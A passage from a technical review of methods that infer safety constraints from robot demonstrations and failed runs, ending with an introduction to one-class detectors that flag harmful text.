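More generally, if the robot moves at most a distance Δx per step, the learner can be certain that a state is forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the edge of the forbidden region. To be sure that one state is forbidden on a path that does better on the task's objective than the demonstrated one, the learner must know that every other state on that path is allowed, so the forbidden state has to be one step from an allowed state. The learner can't determine whether states deeper inside the region are forbidden, but this hardly matters because the robot can't get past the edge to reach them.

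The second and more serious limit is that compliant behavior reveals a prohibition only where obeying it disadvantages the demonstrator. An expert who wants a short path and walks straight along a wall has no shorter alternative, so the walk reveals nothing about the wall. The pharmacy's calls could reveal the rule about unverified callers, because that rule slows the pharmacist down, but they could not reveal a rule against something she never had a reason to do.

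Knowing the form of the rule in advance helps with both problems. In one of the 2018 experiments, a robot crossed hilly ground, and the learner knew that the constraint concerned the steepness of the slope. It recovered the exact limit from one demonstration, because a forbidden slope is forbidden wherever it occurs. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) extended the method to forbidden regions of a known shape, such as a box. If two opposite corners of a box are forbidden, so is everything between them, even where no path has been. The method can classify any state as safe under every rule that fits the data, unsafe under every such rule, or undecided. These classifications can be wrong if the assumed shape is too simple, for instance if the learner assumes one box when there are two.

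### Weighing detours by probability

An expert who is only usually efficient needs a softer version of the inference. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed one, which Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, summarize. A trajectory τ that breaks a constraint has probability zero. Any other has a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward r(τ), so

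P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(r) over all the trajectories that the constraints allow. Forbidding something that the expert never did shrinks Z and makes the observed behavior more probable. The algorithm is greedy, meaning that at each step it adds whichever constraint raises the probability of the demonstrations most, and it aims to add as few as possible.

In the grid example, suppose for simplicity that the reward is minus the number of moves and that the straight route and the two detours are the only routes. If nothing is forbidden, each detour has probability e^(−6) / (e^(−4) + 2e^(−6)), or about 0.107. Forbidding c eliminates the straight route and raises the probability of each detour to 0.5. The two demonstrations together are therefore about 22 times as probable if c is forbidden as if nothing is.

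The greedy choice is wrong if the learner has seen only the first detour. Forbidding b would eliminate both the straight route and the second detour, which passes through b. The observed route would then be the only one left, with probability 1, so forbidding b would fit better than forbidding c, even though it forbids more than the rule does. The learner needs the second demonstration to correct this error.

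### A game between a policy and a constraint

Grids and lists of candidate constraints don't scale to robots with dozens of joints and sensors. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) recasts the problem as a game between a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a constraint c, which assigns a penalty to each action in each situation. Both can be neural networks. J(π, c) is the expected total penalty for policy π under c, and π_E is the expert's policy.

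The policy player finds the policy with the highest reward whose cost is no greater than the expert's. The constraint player then looks at all the policies found so far and picks the constraint that maximizes the average of

J(π, c) − J(π_E, c).

The constraint player puts the cost on things that high-reward policies do and the expert doesn't. The policy player then retrains under the new constraint, and the two keep alternating. On the grid, the first policy takes the straight route, and the constraint player can penalize b, c and d. If the second detour is among the demonstrations, a cost on b or d also counts against the expert, so the penalty shifts to c.

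Kim and colleagues prove that a policy trained under one of the resulting constraints earns at least the expert's reward. It also violates the true constraint no more than the expert does, apart from an error that shrinks as the game goes on. The proof covers only the task the expert demonstrated, and the learned constraint may still be wrong in ways that matter for another task.

When the demonstrations cover only a single task, the learned constraint often forbids too much. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a policy for some randomness so that it keeps exploring, and such a policy visits every reachable state at least occasionally. The constraint that best separates this policy from the expert therefore forbids every state the expert didn't visit. For example, if the only demonstrations in a kitchen showed someone making toast, the learner could conclude that using the sink is forbidden.

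The remedy is to demonstrate several tasks that share one rule. Washing the dishes shows that using the sink is allowed, while the plates stay unbroken in both tasks. A single constraint is learned from all the tasks, so penalizing anything an expert needed to do in any of them counts against it.

The main experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through, with each step inside a wall counted as one violation. The learner had to infer the walls from an expert that walked around them to reach ten different goals, each treated as a separate task. A network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and then averaging their outputs, or taking the largest, didn't work either. One network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze, and the resulting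 policies matched the expert's reward and violations on every task.

The number of tasks needed depends on the aim. To identify a constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 100 even on a 5 × 5 grid with four moves. Being safe on average over new tasks drawn from the same source is easier, and the number of tasks sufficient for it grows with the square of the task's length but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

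Kim and colleagues compared their game with the 2018 method on two simpler problems. For a limit on the robot's position, the error in the learned constraint was 0.000 after ten rounds of the game, against 0.311 for the older method. For a speed limit, it was 0.006 against 0.246. They modified the older method because sampling whole trajectories is impractical when each has more than a thousand steps. Their version used runs from a trained policy instead and fitted the constraint once. For the speed limit, the game's advantage came from refitting the constraint as the policy improved, since its error was still 0.249 after one round. For the position limit, the game's error was already down to 0.052 after one round.

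Kim and colleagues also describe an approach by David Lindner and colleagues that doesn't need to know the expert's goal. It treats all unseen behavior as unsafe and confines the learner to mixtures of the demonstrated behavior. This approach doesn't assume optimality, but the learner may do very badly on a new task because it can only recombine what it has seen.

### Manufacturing the missing violations

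These methods all learn from compliant demonstrations, but each compares the demonstrations with rule-breaking behavior that it has to generate itself. One difficulty is that a run that earns more reward than the expert must contain a violation somewhere, but most of its states may be acceptable.

Peng and Billard handle this with positive-unlabeled learning, whose risk formula appeared earlier. States from the demonstrations are labeled as allowed, and states from the learner's own high-reward runs are an unlabeled mixture. Their first version assumes that the demonstrated states are a random sample of all the allowed ones, so that each allowed state has the same chance f of carrying a label. Then

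P(labeled | state) = f × P(allowed | state).

A classifier estimates the left-hand side if it is trained simply to separate the expert's states from those of the learner. To turn it into a detector of forbidden states, Peng and Billard lower its threshold from 0.5 to 0.5f. If f is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, so a state with a score of 0.3 still counts as allowed even though it looks more like the learner's behavior than the expert's. The value of f can't be read directly from the data, and they tuned it by hand in the experiments.

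The random-sample assumption requires the expert and the learner to behave alike wherever the rule doesn't interfere, which is often unrealistic. A later version, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024), drops this assumption. It first measures how far each state in the learner's runs is from the nearest demonstrated states, and labels the state a reliable violation if it is beyond a chosen distance. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these violations and the demonstrations, retrains the policy under the new constraint, and repeats the cycle. It keeps violations from earlier rounds in memory, because otherwise the classifier tends to forget a forbidden area once the policy stops going there.

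Peng and Billard tested this version on simulated robot arms and a running robot. In one task, the method had to infer from 30 demonstrations that the user wanted the arm to move more slowly than its motors allowed. The learned policy broke the speed limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for maximum-entropy constraint learning, a neural-network method derived from Scobee and Sastry's.

A policy can have a low violation rate even when the learned constraint forbids much more than it should. In a task where the arm had to avoid tall cylinders, the policy was unsafe on only 0.47% of steps. The learned constraint covered 94.2% of the truly forbidden space, but only 47.6% of the space it forbade was truly forbidden, so it ruled out about twice as much space as it should have. A variant that steered the arm differently was unsafe on 0.15% of steps, and only 42.1% of the space it forbade was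 truly forbidden.

The distance threshold largely determines this balance. At zero, the rule forbids almost every state the expert didn't visit, and larger values make it more permissive. Peng and Billard describe the threshold as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region. For the running robot, they set it by guessing that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visited were violations. Much of the information about where the boundary lies therefore comes from the person who chooses the threshold.

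The violation rate depends on how well the policy trains as well as on the constraint. In their earlier paper, Peng and Billard reran a published comparison in which maximum-entropy constraint learning had appeared to beat a simple classifier. They found that both methods had learned equally accurate constraints, and that the classifier's policy did worse because a penalty setting kept growing during training.

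These learners find violations by committing them. That is harmless in a simulator, but a real arm would knock over the objects it was learning to avoid. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method, Counterfactual KKT, that simulates violations in a learned model instead. The method first uses the safe demonstrations to train a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, adds random changes to the expert's actions, and predicts where the changed actions would lead.

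Each imagined run's score is its reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of what could still be earned from the final state. This estimate excludes runs that gain a little reward within the 24 steps by ending in a bad state. If a run scores higher than the expert's actions do in the same model, the method treats it as a violation, without executing it, and trains the constraint network to penalize it. If the expert is optimal and the model's predictions are perfect, every selected run must break the rule. With the learned model, 92% to 100% of the selected runs did, depending on the task.

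The other half of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a smooth problem with constraints. Leaving aside the robot's dynamics, they require

∇r = λ∇c, with λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0,

where r is the reward, c is the constraint function (zero at the boundary and negative inside the allowed region), and ∇ is the direction of steepest increase. In other words, if the expert could earn more by going further in some direction but doesn't, the constraint must be blocking exactly that direction. Where the expert is away from the boundary, λ is zero and the constraint has no effect.

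Zhang and colleagues compared the method with ICSDICE, a 2024 method that also receives a fixed set of runs by policies that may break the rule. In four simulated mazes, the fraction of time steps in violation was 0.042 to 0.093 with the method, compared with 0.140 to 0.209 with ICSDICE. Even a planner that knew the true constraint scored up to 0.060, because its controller clipped corners. The table shows the average number of violating steps in a 1,000-step run for five simulated robots. The last column is for a version trained on the imagined violations alone.

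| Robot and hidden prohibition | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Imagined violations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, moving forward too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 | 16.6 |
| Ant, turning its joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 | 163.4 |
| Hopper, bending its foot too far | 110.6 | 17.6 | 2.1 |
| Cheetah, passing a line behind it | 83.0 | 54.3 | 0.0 |
| Walker, moving forward too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 | 0.0 |

The zeros in the last column are meaningless because the constraint network trained on imagined violations alone rejected every transition in the test data. With that network, the cheetah and the walker earned total rewards of −3 and −6, against 2,338 and 410 with the full method. The network trained on the KKT conditions alone usually allowed too much. Training on both came much closer to the true rule, but the network still allowed a smaller share of behavior than that rule did on all five robots.

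Results in the middle column varied widely between runs, and for the cheetah the difference from ICSDICE is smaller than the spread (54.3 ± 48.9 against 83.0 ± 58.9). Also, only the constraint was learned from purely safe data. Zhang and colleagues trained the robots' policies on a further 200,000 recorded transitions, many of them violations, after using the learned constraint to filter out those it classified as unsafe. The experiment therefore shows that a constraint can be learned without examples of violations, but it doesn't show that the whole system can be trained without them.

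### Forbidden states and hopeless ones

Even with a perfect expert and unlimited data, the learned constraint may not be the one the expert had in mind. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish states in which a failure has already happened, such as a car having hit a tree, from states in which it has become inevitable, such as a car being a meter from the tree at full speed. The backward reachable tube contains both kinds of state.

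A safe expert avoids the whole tube, because nothing can prevent the failure once the expert is inside. Suppose one expert is forbidden to hit the tree, and another is forbidden even to enter a state from which hitting it is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that the two experts have identical best policies. The first has to avoid the tube anyway, and the second avoids the tree because it lies inside the tube. Safe behavior therefore can't show which rule an expert was following, no matter how much of it is observed. Qadri and colleagues also prove that a single round of an idealized version of Kim and colleagues' game recovers exactly the tube.

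This is an advantage for a robot identical to the expert's, because it learns to brake in time as well as to avoid the collision itself. But whether a crash is inevitable depends on the machine. A car traveling at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. On a road too narrow for swerving, an expert driving at 20 meters per second who can brake at 8 meters per second squared must stay at least 25 meters from any obstacle. At the same speed, a truck that brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters. The expert's constraint would treat the truck as safe at 30 meters, although it could no longer avoid a crash. A sports car that brakes at 10 meters per second squared needs only 20 meters, so the same constraint would keep it further back than necessary.

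A constraint learned this way can therefore be too strict or too lax when applied to a different machine, even though the underlying prohibition on hitting things is the same for every machine. To transfer it safely, an engineer would have to recover the original failure states or recompute the tube for the new machine.

### Cautious, habitual and mistaken demonstrators

The demonstrators in most of these experiments were computer programs, trained or programmed to maximize a known reward under the true constraint, whereas people can take a detour for reasons unrelated to either.

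Suppose only c is forbidden in the grid example, but a cautious expert also avoids every cell that touches it, even at a corner. She goes up two rows, across and down again, which takes 8 moves. The detour along the row above is shorter, at 6 moves, so the learner must wrongly conclude that this row also contains a forbidden cell. Repeating the demonstration won't correct the error, because the learner can't distinguish a safety margin from a larger obstacle.

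Chou and colleagues allow for inefficient experts with a tolerance δ. If the expert's cost may exceed the optimum by a fraction δ, only paths that cost less than the expert's cost divided by 1 + δ count as violations. With δ = 0.5, the cautious expert's 8 moves give a limit of 5.33. The straight route is below this limit, so it still counts as a violation, while the 6-move detour correctly no longer does. But if an efficient expert takes 6 moves, the same tolerance gives a limit of 4. The straight route isn't below that, so the learner infers nothing. The right tolerance depends on how cautious the expert is, which the learner can't tell from the demonstrations.

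They also tried a graded version in which people steered a simulated car around an obstacle. They treated any path with a cost more than 10% below the person's as a certain violation. The probability of a violation fell linearly to zero at equal cost, so a path with a 5% lower cost had a probability of one half. The learned map had the largest error of all their experiments.

Habit is harder to deal with, because it looks like strong evidence. A worker may always go around the three middle cells because she learned the route that way, but the probabilistic method treats each trip as a separate decision. In the simplified grid with three routes, each trip multiplies the odds of a prohibition on c, relative to no prohibition, by about 4.7. Ten identical trips multiply them by more than five million, even though the worker chose the route only once. Demonstrations by other people would help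 if their habits differ, but not if they all learned the route from the same teacher.

Kim and colleagues simulated imperfect experts by adding random noise to every action. The learner no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policy earned more reward than the noisy expert and was about as safe. This is encouraging for learning from clumsy demonstrators. It is weaker evidence about cautious or habitual ones, because random noise tends to average out, while a safety margin or a habit always shifts behavior in the same direction.

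An expert who is mistaken about the world can cause either kind of error. If she doesn't know that the straight route exists, the learner infers that it is prohibited. If she breaks the rule by accident, the learner marks what she did as allowed. Suppose she walks through b, c and d on a third trip. The learner now marks all three as allowed, which contradicts the inference from her first detour. The 2018 method resolves such conflicts by discarding the inferred violation, so a single slip removes the prohibition on c. The game is less sensitive to slips because it compares average costs, but it then permits the learner as many violations as the expert committed.

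The learner can also be mistaken about the expert's goal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict it, violations rose on all five robots, by factors of about 1.9 to 5.8. On the ant with the joint limit, violations rose from 15.3 to 89.4 steps per run, slightly worse than ICSDICE. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward as well as its value reduced this to 67.0, but that requires access to the true reward, which the learner was not supposed to have in this test.

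## Simulated control tasks with violating behavior added

Recorded failures remove some of the guesswork that compliant demonstrations leave. If a delivery robot's logs include several trips on which it bumped into people, the learner can conclude that something on those trips was wrong without assuming that anyone acted optimally.

### Toward the successes, away from the failures

Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide the field into methods that copy behavior directly and methods that infer the objective behind it. In 2016 Kyriacos Shiarlis, João Messias and Shimon Whiteson extended a method of the second kind to use failed runs. It describes each run by a list of features, such as the number of seconds spent within a meter of a person. The standard version looks for a policy whose average features match those of the successful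 runs and that is otherwise as random as possible. The extension also rewards the policy for differing from the failed runs. In slightly simplified form, the learner maximizes

H(π) + Σ_k [θ_k(μ_k(π) − μ_k^F) − (λ/2)θ_k²], subject to μ_k(π) = μ_k^S for every feature k.

H(π) is the randomness of the policy, μ_k(π) is the policy's average for feature k, and μ_k^S and μ_k^F are the averages for the successful and failed runs. The learner also chooses the weights θ_k, and λ keeps them from growing too large. The first μ_k(π) uses the starting points of the failed runs, and the second uses those of the successful runs. If the starting points were the same, the constraint would already fix μ_k(π), so the new term could not affect the policy.

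For a given policy, the best weight is θ_k = (μ_k(π) − μ_k^F)/λ. Suppose the failed trips averaged 9 seconds near people and the learner's current policy averages 4. The weight is then −5/λ, so the learned reward penalizes time near people. If the failed trips and the learner's trips take equally long, the weight on duration is zero.

In experiments on simulated tasks and real robot data, adding failures made the method converge faster and generalize better, especially when there were few successful demonstrations. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, describe the benefit as less ambiguity about the reward. Many rewards are consistent with a few successes, and the failures are evidence against some of them.

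But the learner moves away from anything that sets the failures apart on average, such as narrower corridors, whether or not it caused them.

### Finding the bad step in a bad run

The difficulty is that the label belongs to the whole run. If O(z) is again 1 for a forbidden step and 0 for an allowed one, a log of 500 steps marked "bad" shows only that

O(z₁) + O(z₂) + … + O(z₅₀₀) ≥ 1.

The shortcut that the expert avoided on the grid gave a condition of exactly this form, and a second demonstration settled it by elimination.

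That elimination doesn't work in the standard benchmarks because their "safe" runs contain violations. Researchers call a run bad only if its total cost is high, and the safe runs used to test one recent method, SafeMIL, had average costs of about 10 to 16. A step in a safe run may therefore still be forbidden, so the learner has to compare how often steps appear instead.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses multiple-instance learning, which trains on labels attached to groups of items, called bags. A label normally shows whether a bag contains at least one item of a given kind. Each bag in *SafeMIL* holds K whole runs, rather than the steps of a single run. One bag is drawn from a small set of bad runs and the other from a larger, unlabeled set of safe and bad runs. If a share p of the unlabeled runs is safe, the second bag contains at least one safe run with probability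 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 10%, that probability is 10% for one run, 81% for 16 and over 99.99% for 128, the bag size used in the main experiments.

A neural network assigns a cost c between 0 and 1 to each action a in each situation s. The score of a bag B is the average total cost of its runs,

S(B) = (1/K) Σ_runs Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t),

where γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Training minimizes

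−log[e^S(bad) / (e^S(bad) + e^S(unlabeled))],

which falls as the bad bag's score rises above the other's.

Training can learn costs for individual steps because different runs share steps. Suppose a typical bad run includes 60 steps at full speed and a typical unlabeled run includes 20, while both include 30 left turns. Ignoring γ, raising the cost of full speed by 0.1 widens the gap between the two runs' scores by 4, while raising the cost of left turns doesn't change it. Training therefore gives full speed a high cost.

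Burnwal and colleagues prove that the bad bag scores higher with the same probability, 1 − (1 − p)^K, if all bad runs have similar costs. This assumption is strong because a single safe run among 128 lowers the average by less than 1%, which ordinary variation among the bad runs could easily cancel. Large bags probably help mainly because averaging smooths out that variation.

The agent then learns by copying the unlabeled runs, each weighted by e^(−C/β), where C is the run's estimated cost. With β at 0.5, a run with an estimated cost of 1 counts about 55 times as much as one with an estimated cost of 3.

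### From a learned cost to a constrained policy

The unlabeled runs in the SafeMIL experiments came only from the bottom and top quarters of the cost range, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) allows runs of any cost, as long as most earn a high reward. Its network learns to give a bad run a higher total cost than a randomly chosen unlabeled run. Some of these comparisons are wrong, since the unlabeled run may be just as bad, but they are right on average.

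OSIL next estimates Q(s, a), the total future cost of taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterward. The policy should solve

minimize −E[log π(a|s)] subject to E[Q(s, π(s))] ≤ b.

The first expression is ordinary imitation of the unlabeled runs, which stands in for maximizing a reward the learner never sees. The second limits the expected cost to b. SafeMIL can only choose which runs to copy, whereas OSIL can also learn to depart from a recorded action that leads to a violation.

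In practice, OSIL replaces the limit with a penalty, αE[Q], and raises α when the policy's actions have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones. The calculation no longer uses the threshold b, so the policy's strictness depends on a base value for α that the developer sets by hand, and the results were sensitive to that value.

### Results with labeled bad runs

SafeMIL and OSIL were tested on the same six simulated tasks. In three of them, a walker, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant" must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. In the other three, a small robot circles inside boundaries, travels to goals or presses buttons while avoiding hazards. The table shows SafeMIL's results with 50 bad runs and 200 unlabeled ones. Returns and costs are normalized so that a policy trained with the true reward and cost has a return of 1 and a cost of 0. The last column gives the lowest cost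 among three other methods that used the same bad runs.

| Task | Imitating unlabeled runs: return / cost | SafeMIL: return / cost | Best of three other methods: cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.97 / 14.72 | 0.99 / 1.19 | 6.91 |
| Swimmer | 0.87 / 89.79 | 0.87 / 10.16 | 60.43 |
| Ant | 1.00 / 38.51 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 25.68 |
| Circle | 1.08 / 83.38 | 0.94 / 39.18 | 4.83 |
| Goal | 1.70 / 10.33 | 1.46 / 5.61 | 10.97 |
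| Button | 1.02 / −10.69 | 0.95 / −10.26 | −15.41 |

The bad runs clearly helped on the speed-limit tasks, where the agent gave up little or no reward. They didn't help SafeMIL on the button task, and on the circle task a simpler method, which learns to prefer unlabeled runs to bad ones, was much safer than SafeMIL. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best alternative, but one of the six ratios used to calculate that median compares two negative costs, so that ratio has no clear meaning.

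OSIL, also with 50 bad runs, did about 2.8 times better on safety than the best alternative, averaged over the six tasks. Burnwal and colleagues also ran it with the true cost in place of the learned one. This made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks. On the goal and button tasks, the learned cost produced safe policies that earned less reward than those trained with the true cost, a sign that the learned cost was too restrictive.

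Neither comparison includes the most important alternative here, an agent that simply copies safe runs. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) does include one. Its method trains a policy to differ as much as possible from the bad runs. It estimates how much more common each step is in the bad runs than in the unlabeled ones, learns a reward that is low for steps more common in the bad runs, and copies the unlabeled data with more weight on steps that lead to high reward. In the results below, the unlabeled data held 400 safe runs and 1,600 bad ones.

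| Task (cost limit) | Imitating the whole pile: return / cost | Imitating safe runs only: return / cost | UNIQ: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals (25) | 27.1 / 48.8 | 25.9 / 26.0 | 23.4 / 27.1 |
| Car, goals (25) | 34.1 / 52.0 | 26.2 / 23.6 | 27.9 / 31.0 |
| Point robot, buttons (25) | 29.2 / 118.7 | 16.4 / 29.1 | 10.3 / 19.1 |
| Car, buttons (50) | 21.0 / 191.4 | 4.4 / 56.7 | 5.1 / 65.8 |

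UNIQ was far safer than imitating every run in the mixed dataset, but imitating only the safe runs was safer still on three of the four tasks. When half the runs in the dataset were safe, UNIQ was instead safer than imitating safe runs on all four tasks and stayed within every safety limit. When only one run in 17 was safe, it was less safe on all four and exceeded every limit. The labeled bad runs were most useful when the dataset also contained many safe runs.

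UNIQ was also safer partly because it accomplished less. With the half-safe pile, its return on the point robot's button task was 8.8, compared with 16.4 for imitation of safe runs, and its returns on the other three tasks were lower too. Hoang and colleagues explain that few high-reward actions are left on the button tasks once the agent avoids what the bad runs did.

### Expert runs and bad runs together

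A later method, ContraDICE, uses labeled examples of both kinds. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, minimize

D(d_π ‖ d_G) − αD(d_π ‖ d_B),

where d_π, d_G and d_B describe how often the learner, the expert and the bad demonstrator take each action in each situation, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This is the same pull and push as in the 2016 method, but without features that somebody has to choose beforehand. If α is below 1, so that the pull toward the expert is stronger, the objective is convex and much easier to optimize. A modified version that allowed α to reach or exceed 1 generally performed poorly.

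The method learned from one expert run, 10 or 25 bad runs and a large set of unlabeled runs. It averaged 94.1 over 18 datasets covering walking robots, robotic hands and a simulated kitchen, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Without the bad runs it averaged 78.8, and adding them raised the average score on every dataset. The largest gain, from 34.5 to 92.1, was in a task where a robotic hand moves a ball to a target. Imitating the single expert run scored 2.9, and imitating the unlabeled runs scored 26.4.

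These gains are impressive, but the "bad" runs were only unskilled. They came from random or mediocre controllers, or from the weaker demonstrations in each collection, and didn't break any specified rule. The experiments also didn't measure safety cost. They show that failures can help an agent learn a task from very few expert runs, but they are weaker evidence that failures can teach it a prohibition.

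### How many bad runs are enough

On a task with a speed limit for a simulated cheetah, UNIQ reached a cost of zero with a single labeled bad run. Two older methods had costs of 823.0 and 575.5 with one bad run, and 311.0 and 550.2 with ten. One run may have been enough for UNIQ because the rule is so simple and the bad runs, with an average cost of about 622, were so different from the safe ones, which averaged 14.

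More bad runs helped on the two goal tasks, where hazards are scattered around a course that changes with each episode. As Hoang and colleagues increased the number from 25 to 500, costs generally fell, and with enough bad runs UNIQ became safer than imitation of safe runs. OSIL's performance on the circle task likewise declined gradually as Burnwal and colleagues cut the number of bad runs from 50 to 20, 10 and 5.

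ContraDICE performed about as well with one expert run and ten bad runs as with three to five expert runs alone. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad runs are equivalent to one good run. That ratio probably depends on the unlabeled data, which already contained many runs like the bad ones.

The meaning of the "bad" label matters as well as the number of examples that carry it. When Burnwal and colleagues included both low-reward and high-cost runs in OSIL's file of bad examples, none of the methods they tested learned a safe policy on either of two tasks. An agent can fail to reach a goal by standing still, circling or wandering off, and a small file can't cover all of these in addition to the dangerous behavior. A developer who labels every disappointing run "bad" may lose the information about which runs were unsafe.

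### Why simply adding failures isn't enough

An ordinary imitator copies its training data, so adding failures to that data gives it more bad movements to copy. Hoang and colleagues also tried versions that had only the bad runs and learned to make those actions less likely. These performed inconsistently, since there are countless ways to differ from a bad run and most of them are also useless. They sought to use expert, bad and unlabeled runs together through a simple adaptation of an older method, which averaged 9.2 on 18 datasets, compared with 94.1 for ContraDICE.

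Miyamoto and colleagues studied the problem with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a cube more than 4 centimeters above a table. They recorded 50 successful and 50 failed attempts by a person steering the arm. They started with Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a standard method that predicts a sequence of future movements from camera images and the arm's position. They warn that mixing failures into the data can destabilize such a method, because successful and failed attempts contain different movements in similar situations.

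The main change was to give each demonstration its own small set of adjustable parameters, which alter the network's attention. An extra training term pushes the attention patterns for successes and failures apart, so the network can learn from a failure without treating it as another way to do the task. When the arm starts a new attempt, the system finds the successful demonstration with the most similar opening image and uses that demonstration's parameters.

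They also selected which failures to keep. After a first round of training, they measured how much each failure's attention pattern differed from the patterns that the successes' numbers would produce on the same images. A small difference suggests a near miss, such as a grasp that slipped at the last moment. They then retrained the network on all 50 successes and ten selected failures. With these changes, failure data improved the success rate, and the measure identified failures worth adding. Preferring near misses follows the same logic as contrast pairs. But dropping a cube isn't a violation, and the study covers only one task.

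### Simulated costs and real hazards

In all the safety benchmarks, the researchers hid the costs from the learner but used them to decide which runs were bad, so the labels were almost perfectly accurate. Burnwal and colleagues did test OSIL with mislabeled runs on the circle task. It still beat the alternatives when 20% of the runs labeled bad were mislabeled, and got worse as that share rose to 50%. Those errors were random, so they don't imitate a real incident file, where the errors would mostly be violations left out because nobody noticed them.

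The simulated violations are also unusually easy to find because the agent can break the rule repeatedly without consequences. In the SafeMIL data, bad runs had average costs between 88 and 325. A real accident may involve only one wrong action, after which the run ends. To save computing time, SafeMIL trains on short pieces of runs, five steps long in the speed tasks. If a 1,000-step run contained a single forbidden step, a random five-step piece would include it about 0.5% of the time, and a bag of 128 such pieces would miss it more than half the time. A method that compares frequencies could easily overlook such a violation.

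Average costs can also hide the worst runs. With the half-safe pile, UNIQ's average cost on the point robot's goal task was 23.5, just under the limit of 25, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 101.0. That might be acceptable for a soft constraint on motor wear, but not for a rule against hitting people.

Researchers can also use the known cost to check whether a penalty is too weak or a learned cost forbids too much. A developer working with real incidents would have to choose the same settings without that check, and couldn't safely test them on the robot.

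## Detectors trained on safe text compared with detectors trained on harmful text

Researchers can test detectors on existing text instead of staging new violations, so they can compare the two kinds of training data more directly than in robotics. Unlike supervised detectors, one-class methods learn from safe text alone, so nobody has to collect harmful text or predict new kinds of harm. But they work only if harmful text is unusual and most harmless text isn't.

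### Modeling safe text alone

Both kinds of detector first convert each text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which they treat as the coordinates of a point. The numbers can come from an encoder, a neural network that produces similar lists for texts with similar meanings, or from a language model's internal activity as it processes the text.

The simplest one-class method measures how far a new point x lies from the average μ of the safe points. Safe texts vary more in some directions than in others, so the method uses the Mahalanobis distance,

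D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose a pharmacy measures the length of each message and how many medicines it names, both scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. A message at (2, 2) is long and names many medicines, and its distance is 2.1. A message at (2, −2) is just as long but names very few, and its distance is 6.3, although the two points are equally far from the average in the ordinary sense. In an illustration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, found that this scaling raised AUROC from 0.733 to 0.944.

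In many dimensions, almost all safe texts can lie far from their average. With 1,024 uncorrelated numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, D² averages 1,024, so almost every safe text lies in a thin shell about 32 from the average. Ganguly and colleagues found this pattern in 10,000 real prompts. A text at a distance of 10 would score as exceptionally safe, even though none of the safe texts lie near it.

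The one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the safe points instead. It scores a new point by its similarity to the training points xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ.

The exponential is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. Training sets the cutoff ρ and the weights αᵢ, most of which are zero. The detector flags any point with a negative score. The developer chooses γ, which determines how quickly the exponential falls with distance. A large γ produces a small separate region around each training text, while a small γ produces one broad region. The developer also chooses ν, which caps the share of training texts outside the boundary. With ν at 0.05 and 10,000 safe texts, at most 500 fall outside.

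Support vector data description (SVDD) finds the smallest sphere that holds most of the safe points. Deep SVDD trains a neural network φ to make that sphere small by minimizing the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² over the safe texts, where c is a fixed center. The detector then scores a text by its distance from c. A network can reduce the average to zero by mapping every possible text to c, which would make it useless as a detector, so developers have to restrict the network or stop training early.

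*Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion* (2023) points out that one-class methods are designed to learn a bounded safe region, whereas an ordinary classifier such as logistic regression divides the whole space in two. A new kind of harm far from every training example falls outside a bounded region but can land on either side of a dividing line. This is the best technical argument for one-class methods, although a new kind of harmless text falls outside the region too.

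### Adding a few outliers

Some designs add a limited number of outliers to the safe data. In outlier exposure, the developer collects text unlike the safe data, which need not include the harms that the detector will later meet. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the training objective, which in slightly simplified form is to minimize

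E[L(f(x), y)] + λE[L_OE(f(x′))].

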